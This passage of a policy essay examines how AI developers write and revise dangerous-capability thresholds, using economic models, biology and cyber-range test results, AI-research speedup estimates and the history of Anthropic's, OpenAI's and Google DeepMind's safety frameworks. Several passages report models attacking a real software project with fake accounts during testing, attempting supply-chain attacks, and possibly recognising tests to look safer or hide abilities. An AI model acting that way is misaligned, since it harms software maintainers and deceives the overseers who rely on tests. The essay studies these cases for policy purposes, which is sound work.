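- If γ is below γ\*, the agent does as it likes.
- If γ is between γ\* and a higher cutoff γ\*\*, the agent would like to do more but has to stay at the limit.
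- If γ is above γ\*\*, the agent asks for an audit, and the principal assigns the action that is right for the facts.

An agent that asks for an audit without a strong enough case gets punished. This keeps agents with weaker cases from trying their luck.

Auditing everyone is never the best rule, no matter how cheap audits are, because the principal does better by offering agents with weak enough cases a low action without an audit. When audits are more expensive, the principal may prefer to audit only a middle range of cases and let the strongest ones through unchecked. This works only if the principal will stick to its decisions after an audit, even when it knows they are wrong. Halac and Yared doubt that real organizations can do this. If the principal cannot, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause whenever auditing is worth its cost.

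Governments already use such rules. Until 2010, Germany could depart from its fiscal limits if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, a narrower clause has allowed departures for natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament, rather than the finance ministry, has to approve each use, along with a plan to repay the extra debt.

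The equivalent for a capability threshold would be a limit of 40, below which the developer could release models as it likes. To release a model that scores 60 without safeguards, it would have to show its evidence to a checker who could refuse. OpenAI's escape clause for its High threshold has a limit and stated circumstances, but OpenAI itself confirms whether those circumstances have arisen, so in Halac and Yared's terms the agent audits itself.

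Halac and Yared assume that audits are perfectly accurate. They conjecture that their results would survive small errors, but that a very inaccurate audit would only burn money. Current AI tests are weak, but an audit need not be as inaccurate as the tests, because checking whether the developer's evidence supports what it wants to do is easier than establishing whether a model is dangerous. If the study pointed to 40 and the developer is acting on 80, a competent outsider with access to the files can already see that.

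### What abuse costs in the 40-or-80 example

The same example shows how all three ways of writing a threshold compare. The loss is again the full loss to society, and the study is right 90% of the time. The fixed threshold stays at 40 whatever the study finds, with an average loss of 10.

Under a standing standard, the developer decides after seeing the study. If it always heeds the study, the average cost is 6. Let *b* be the chance that it acts on 80 when the study points to 40. Acting on 80 then has an expected cost of 90, compared with 2 for staying at 40. The study points to 40 half the time, so the average cost is

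6 + ½ × 88*b* = 6 + 44*b*.

Under an amendable commitment, the threshold starts at 40 and the developer amends it to 80 if the study points there. Suppose each amendment costs 4 in staff time, delay and legal work. The developer makes a justified amendment half the time, which adds 2 and brings the average to 8. Let *a* be the chance that it pushes through an amendment to 80 when the study points to 40. That has an expected cost of 94 instead of 2, so the average cost is

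8 + ½ × 92*a* = 8 + 46*a*.

| Chance of unjustified loosening | Fixed threshold | Standing standard (chance is *b*) | Amendable commitment (chance is *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2% | 10 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 10 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 14.8 | 17.2 |

A standing standard beats the fixed threshold only if *b* is below 4/44, or about 9%. An amendable commitment beats it only if *a* is below 2/46, or about 4%. These conditions are demanding. If a developer overrode one in ten inconvenient studies, its discretion would do more harm than a cautious threshold that nobody could change.

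The amendable commitment beats the standing standard when

44*b* > 2 + 46*a*.

Even if nobody ever got an unjustified amendment through, *b* would have to be above about 4.5% for the procedure to be worthwhile. If *a* equals *b*, the procedure is never worthwhile, because a developer that loosens its threshold by amendment as readily as by private judgment causes the same harm and adds paperwork. Amendment therefore helps only if it makes *a* smaller than *b*, which means that outsiders must be able to see the loosening and contest it.

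Suppose a developer would abuse discretion 20% of the time and would try to push through unjustified amendments equally often. An amendable threshold does better than discretion only if outsiders stop more than about 26% of those attempts, assuming the failed attempts do no harm. It does better than a fixed threshold as well only if they stop more than about 78%. Amendment procedures differ greatly in whether they give anyone the power to block an amendment.

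Visibility can also deter an attempt. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm saves 11 by ignoring a study that points to 40, because it avoids a cost of 20 and accepts an average cost of 9. An amendment costing 4 reduces that gain to 7. The developer won't try if it expects to lose more than 7 in canceled contracts or legal trouble from publishing an amendment that its own study contradicts. A private judgment under an existing standard gives customers and lawyers much less to react to.

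A precise threshold is also vulnerable because the developer usually runs the test. The developer could choose an easy version, or stop looking for ways to get dangerous answers out of the model once the score is comfortably low. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described pressure on risk assessments. If such pressure produced a falsely low score for a model that really scores 60, the fixed threshold would never trigger, and the expected cost would be 50 instead of 10. Each 10% chance of this adds 4 to the fixed threshold's average cost. This can also happen under the other two forms, so it is a reason to have someone else check the tests under all three.

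These numbers are only illustrative, and the break-even points change a lot when the losses change. Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 and the study is right 99% of the time. A standing standard then beats the fixed threshold only if *b* is below about 1%. When the stakes are higher, a more accurate study does not help much if the decider can ignore it.

Applying the comparison to a real threshold would require estimates of the study's accuracy, the two losses, the cost of an amendment, and above all *a* and *b*. Independent reviewers could estimate *b* by going through past releases under vague standards and judging how often the company was more lenient than its evidence allowed, but they would need evidence that companies seldom publish in full. They could estimate *a* by examining amendments that loosened a threshold. This should be easier in California, where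 large developers must now publish their reasons for changing the framework the law requires. Until someone does this work, nobody can say with much confidence whether a given developer is above or below 9% or 4%.

### Whether reputation is enough

Developers can reply that they have plenty to lose. A company whose model helped someone start an epidemic would lose customers and staff, and governments might shut it down. On this view, the market already punishes careless judgment, so a company that wants to sell models for years will not risk its reputation for one release.

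The theory supports this reply if the effect is strong enough. In Amador and colleagues' model, the cap loosens as the bias shrinks. With θ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a government whose β rises from 0.8 to 0.95 should be free in about 86% of cases instead of half. Halac and Yared point out that a principal can give an unbiased agent full flexibility. If reputation made the developer count the whole harm, the objection to its discretion would no longer apply.

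Reputation comes closest to doing this when failures are frequent and customers can trace them to the company that caused them. A developer whose model keeps deleting customers' files will hear about it within days and has a strong reason to fix the problem. Reputation works less well for severe misuse. Suppose a dangerous model released without safeguards leads to an epidemic one time in 50, and the epidemic causes a loss of 5,000, which gives the average loss of 100. The other 49 times, nothing visible happens, the company's judgment looks sound, and its competitors may conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary.

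A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth 300 in the same units, it can bear at most 6% of the epidemic's harm of 5,000, well below the 22% at which it would start to heed a study pointing to 40. The greater the catastrophe, the smaller the share a bankrupt company can bear, so reputation restrains the developer least for the harms that capability thresholds exist to prevent.

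A bad decision will damage a company's reputation only if outsiders can recognize it as bad, however much the company has to lose. A vague promise makes this as hard for customers and journalists as for the Attorney General. Reputation therefore works better alongside a precise threshold than as a replacement for one.

It can also make a precise threshold harder to correct. Headlines about a company weakening its safety policy may look much the same whether or not the change was justified, and the lost trust adds to the amendment cost. In the example, a justified amendment reduces the expected loss from 18 to 10, a gain of 8. If the expected reaction raises the amendment cost above 8, even a fair developer will leave the threshold at 40.

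## How well dangerous capabilities can be measured

The case for waiting depends on how soon the tests improve, which varies by capability. The evidence on biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research differs a lot in how clear it is and how quickly it arrives.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. A co-author of the trial described here, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But someone with excellent written instructions can still contaminate cells or misuse equipment, so a high test score doesn't show that a novice with the model could make anything.

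Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology work in a real laboratory. The few earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use ordinary websites such as Google and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous content. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

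The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written procedures, and the list of supplies included things they didn't need. Their five tasks, which modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, were handling pipettes, growing human cells, cloning DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the middle three tasks. Only nine people did, four with AI and five without.

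| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval for the main result is very wide, so AI might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. With so few people finishing, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation for the one-sided test the researchers used, AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase with the same probability would take about 1,300 people in each group.

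Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. An analysis that pools success and failure across the five tasks gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task. But Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

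Suppose a developer had decided to apply its safeguards if this trial showed that AI raised novices' success by at least 10 percentage points. For growing cells, the AI group did about 13.5 points better, which crosses the threshold, although the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +28 points. For the three core tasks together, the AI group did 1.4 points worse, and the interval of about −10 to +7 excludes a 10-point gain. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on which task the developer wrote into the threshold. Percentage points may also be the wrong unit, because a rise from 6.6% to 13% is well under 10 points but nearly doubles the number of people who succeed.

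### The grey zone

Six days after the trial came out, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests alone weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but the one by Hong and colleagues fits the description, and that trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

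Anthropic called it a "zone of ambiguity" when the evidence can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Models end up there because quick tests check only for something a dangerous model would need, such as knowledge of how to fix a failed experiment. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety, but a model can score high without being dangerous.

Researchers can fill part of the gap by testing people at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 with a technical background and programming experience did longer tasks, including coding. Such a study is cheaper than a laboratory trial and shows whether people can get useful answers from a model, but not whether they could do laboratory work such as keeping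 cells alive.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Participants in the large trial finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so even the newest model they could have used was about six months old by then. Anthropic has also complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model gives little dangerous help, because that finding may be wrong about the model's stronger successors. A finding that a model does give dangerous help stays useful, since its successors probably do too. A developer that waits for trials before tightening its safeguards will therefore get usable evidence, though late. One that hopes trials will justify loosening a cautious threshold will usually get evidence about a model it has already replaced, which makes it very hard to reach the reliability of five in six that a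 fair decider would need in the earlier example.

Expert forecasts are faster than trials. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. One trial is too few to show how much a developer could rely on expert opinion while waiting for trial results, but checking such predictions against several trials would show this.

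More recent trials may be clearer. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strict biological safeguards in October 2026 partly by pointing to "concerning results in bio uplift trials". That phrase doesn't include an effect size, so outsiders can't judge from it whether Anthropic's models are still in the grey zone.

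A precise threshold can still work there if it states what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, a developer applies safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. With the 10-point threshold, the developer would apply them unless the whole interval lay below 10. The growing-cells result would then trigger the safeguards, and the three-task result would not. The rule gives a definite answer in both cases, even though nobody knows the true effect of AI.

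### Breaking into a hardened network

Hacking is easier to test because researchers can use a simulated network in place of a real one and run the same attack many times without recruiting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds such networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them.

In April 2026, the best result on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, was still inconsistent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, AISI reported. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

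AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

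| Model | Network | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The exact binomial intervals account only for chance variation across a small number of runs. After April's result, someone could reasonably have argued either that the model would usually fail or that it would usually succeed. Only one of those views is reasonable after December's result, even though the network was harder.

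The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model could do without them. Two other test conditions made the attack easier. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the models would defeat a company whose staff noticed the attack and fought back.

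A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. Zero Energy tests something very similar to the second ability. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached Critical.

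Supporters of waiting could fairly cite this case. If a developer had tied a threshold to The Last Ones in April, the test would have been outdated by December. The evidence also became decisive between those months.

The evidence became decisive largely because the models had moved well beyond the doubtful range, as a model scoring 90 would in the earlier example with thresholds at 40 and 80. The better evidence also came too late to inform OpenAI's choice of safeguards for Astra. OpenAI had to make that choice months earlier, when it could say only that it was unable to rule out the Critical level. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

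A test that takes a few days can easily fit into a release schedule, while an eight-week laboratory trial usually can't. In cybersecurity, building the test is the slow part. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to last much longer.

### Putting a number on automated research

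Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions that must both hold for a model to cross it. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI's own work rather than, for example, extra computing power.

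Nobody can directly observe AI's effect on Anthropic's work, since that would require a second Anthropic whose staff had no AI. Researchers instead use proxies such as task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for a job that a model can do alone. In June, METR (2026) reported that current agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

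Even precise-looking trends in task length can change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could do reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the older estimate implies tasks about 2.8 times as long, and the newer one about 5.9 times. A developer that used such a trend to predict when a model would cross a threshold would have been wrong by months.

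METR tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

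The speedup estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of 2, but Lorica's range runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3. If the error stays proportional to the speedup, Lorica's whole range would be below 2 only if the central estimate were below about 1.4, and above 2 only if it were above about 3.6. Between those values, the evidence can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

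People who looked at the same evidence disagreed. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The error range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

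In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Its review of the matching section of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026) also came months later, in May.

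Outsiders can't easily check these assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep information from competitors. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would have let other researchers evaluate it but would not have settled the matter.

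There isn't even a rough number for misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument that this risk was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. That reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. They also found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

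The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions didn't change during its checks.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field needs far more concrete evidence before it can have proper standards. This supports the real-options argument's view that the science is still immature. It also suggests a drawback to staying vague while the science matures, because researchers can't test a claim that nobody has stated clearly.

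### Which way the errors run

Some errors make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better instructions, better tools or more computing time. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, for example, how far a model got depended on how much text it could process during the attack. A developer that stops testing early will report a lower ability than a determined attacker might find. In the laboratory trial, participants often failed to get correct DNA sequences out of the models. These failures partly reflect the limits of novices, which a threshold for novices should measure, but a real attacker could practice for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

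A saturated test, on which the best models get nearly full marks, can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. A far stronger successor could not score higher, so the test would not show the increase in danger. In biology, the quick tests give high marks to models that may or may not be able to help a novice in the laboratory. A developer who treated those marks as proof of danger would judge some harmless models to be dangerous.

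*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the results of tests on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The Elite level leaves room to measure stronger models. But the model did better on Hard than on Medium, which shows that the labels don't quite match how difficult the challenges are for models. A threshold of "half the Hard challenges" would have the same problem.

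Models that recognize a test may behave better or perform worse than they would in real use, and both mostly make them look safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test, newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

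Simplified settings make a model look more dangerous. AISI noted earlier in 2026 that its cyber ranges lacked human defenders, defensive software, and any penalty for setting off alarms.

When a test resembles the real task, a fair decision-maker would usually trust a high score more than a low one. A model can't break into a simulated network 12 times out of 12 by accident, even if it has noticed the simulation. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also not have tried, or the testers may have given up too soon.

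### How exact a threshold the evidence supports

In cybersecurity, a developer can already base a precise threshold on a test result. It could require safeguards for any model that breaks into a hardened network, with no deliberately planted way in, in at least half of 12 attempts. The exact pass mark hardly matters at present, because one of the three models AISI tested never succeeded and the other two always did. The choice of network matters more because the network will need replacing every few months, so the threshold should describe the kind of network and let an outside body choose the current one. A higher threshold, for models that can beat active defenders, would need a test that includes active defenders.

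The evidence in biology is good enough to set a precise trigger for precaution, but not to measure precisely how much a model helps someone make a weapon. A developer can choose a score on quick tests above which it stops claiming that the risk is low and applies safeguards. A numerical threshold based on laboratory work is possible for a common step such as growing cells. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in that step, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial. Even a trial that large would miss a moderate effect on the full sequence of tasks, because so few novices complete it.

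Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a precise factor of 2, but the measurement is accurate only to within about 50% at best. Such a threshold can still bind if its definition also specifies who makes the estimate, which data they use and which end of the error range counts. METR's estimate would have triggered the threshold if the upper end counted, but Anthropic could continue for a long time before triggering it if the lower end did.

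No test for misalignment yet supports a numerical threshold. For now, a general promise to keep the risk low is probably the best a developer can honestly make, but the developer can add precise promises about what evidence it will collect, who may see that evidence and by when.

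## What became of thresholds written early

Three developers have publicly revised their safety frameworks since 2023, leaving a record of what happened to their early thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind four of its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI apparently only two of its Preparedness Framework. If the real-options argument is right, some early thresholds should have turned out wrong and done damage because the company couldn't easily change them.

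### Anthropic's first numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for more capable ones. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models required safeguards it did not yet have. It also promised to run full tests every three months, devote 1% of compute to elicitation, and leave a sixfold buffer, counting both computing power and better algorithms, between the models it tested and a dangerous one.

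These numbers lasted thirteen months. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company said that three-month rounds had led its teams to test often instead of well. It also said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how big the buffer should be, which is the premise of the real-options argument.

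Setting specific numbers did little damage. Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic elicitation techniques out of others, and changed its test tasks for autonomy without amending the policy. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the policy's sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay counted as a breach only because the policy set a specific interval rather than requiring "regular" tests.

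Anthropic later concluded that one of its early thresholds was wrong. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep going without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic chose that threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threat. By late 2024 it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. Anthropic didn't activate ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025, so it never had to apply them because of the mistaken threshold. In the example with thresholds at 40 and 80, this is the lucky case in which better evidence arrives before any model falls between the two.

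Version 2.2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic issued it on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard, which requires protection against theft of the model's weights, already made an exception for highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological threat requires many people to have unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards) than through theft. But Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, has since written that stopping skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. So feasibility may also have influenced the change.

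### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document" and replaced it sixteen months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for safeguards. *Preparedness Framework v2* limits formal tracking to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and describes setting "thresholds we can measure".

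OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Critical level of persuasion for models whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI later dropped its persuasion thresholds, explaining that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that explanation unconvincing. He argued that the need for a wider response from society doesn't relieve the company of its own part.

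OpenAI also adopted a general test for which dangers get thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Less understood dangers go into separate "research categories". The test responds to the worry about immature science, but applied strictly, it means the company promises to do less about dangers that are harder for researchers to measure.

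Tracked capabilities don't necessarily have measurable thresholds either. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI makes each generation of models arrive five times as fast for several months. The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has defined neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold is reached. That figure corresponds to about seven months at five times the old speed, while three months would give fifteen months' worth. The post proposes halting when models can do tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

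Google DeepMind's latest changes made its framework stricter. Google DeepMind (2024) set its first thresholds, called critical capability levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. According to the AGORA archive's summary of Google DeepMind (2025), version 2.0 was organized around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, which could make a threshold more accurate or just narrower.

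*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update, added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A threshold written early can therefore turn out to need an earlier warning level below it, as well as turning out to be too cautious.

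### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's biggest revision was version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic no longer promises to do alone.

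The most important item to move to the second list was security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the governance institute GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't keep up. With this change, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

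Anthropic had already been broadening the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions. In version 1.0, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, it needs no such clause for the stronger safeguards because it hasn't promised to implement them.

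Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests couldn't show clearly whether models had passed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is currently impossible. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

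Karnofsky had helped to invent the approach he was now dismantling, having worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. The case for if-then commitments was that a company would hurry to build safeguards if it had publicly called a model unsafe without them, since falling short would be embarrassing. Regulators could later require whatever worked. If reckless competitors forced a developer to continue anyway, it was supposed to announce that its work was no longer safe, which would alarm people into acting.

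By 2026 Karnofsky thought this plan had relied too much on the tests. It assumed that companies would reach a recognizable line early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince everyone else. Instead, Anthropic reached the grey zone and stayed there. He expected that a company pausing there would look alarmist and please its competitors. He had also expected companies to refuse to make promises they could not keep, and had not expected people to treat the promises as nearly impossible to revise.

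He doesn't think the old policy failed entirely. Making models resist jailbreaks took work from many parts of the company, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without a public requirement. The goal was hard but achievable. The security work had more mixed results, since focusing on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

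Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next, higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the protections they required in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, though he is not a neutral judge.

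The 40-or-80 example shows why such pressure is plausible. When safeguards cost the developer 20, it heeded a study pointing to danger as long as it bore more than 22% of the harm. If crossing the threshold meant a pause that cost it 60, it would have to bear more than 67%. A harsher consequence therefore makes the developer less likely to admit that it has crossed the threshold. One solution is to soften the consequence, as Anthropic did. Another is to have somebody else do the measuring, which Karnofsky's testimony supports at least as well as it supports softening.

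He began pushing for the change in February 2025, so it took about a year. He now thinks that a rigid commitment is useful only if the people writing it can predict what will be worth doing, and that this is harder than he had believed. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, which the company can miss, though doing so would be embarrassing. Anthropic put such goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and by April it had reported meeting two of them.

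### What the broken promise cost

Many people had taken the pause commitment literally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy tied the company to the mast. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear".

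Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities" and never explained what a commitment was, and that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgment in making the promises sound ironclad. He still prefers version 3.0, because he thinks nobody could sensibly specify crisp thresholds years in advance. His account is good evidence for the real-options argument because, despite his obvious interest in the company, he had no obvious reason to criticize himself.

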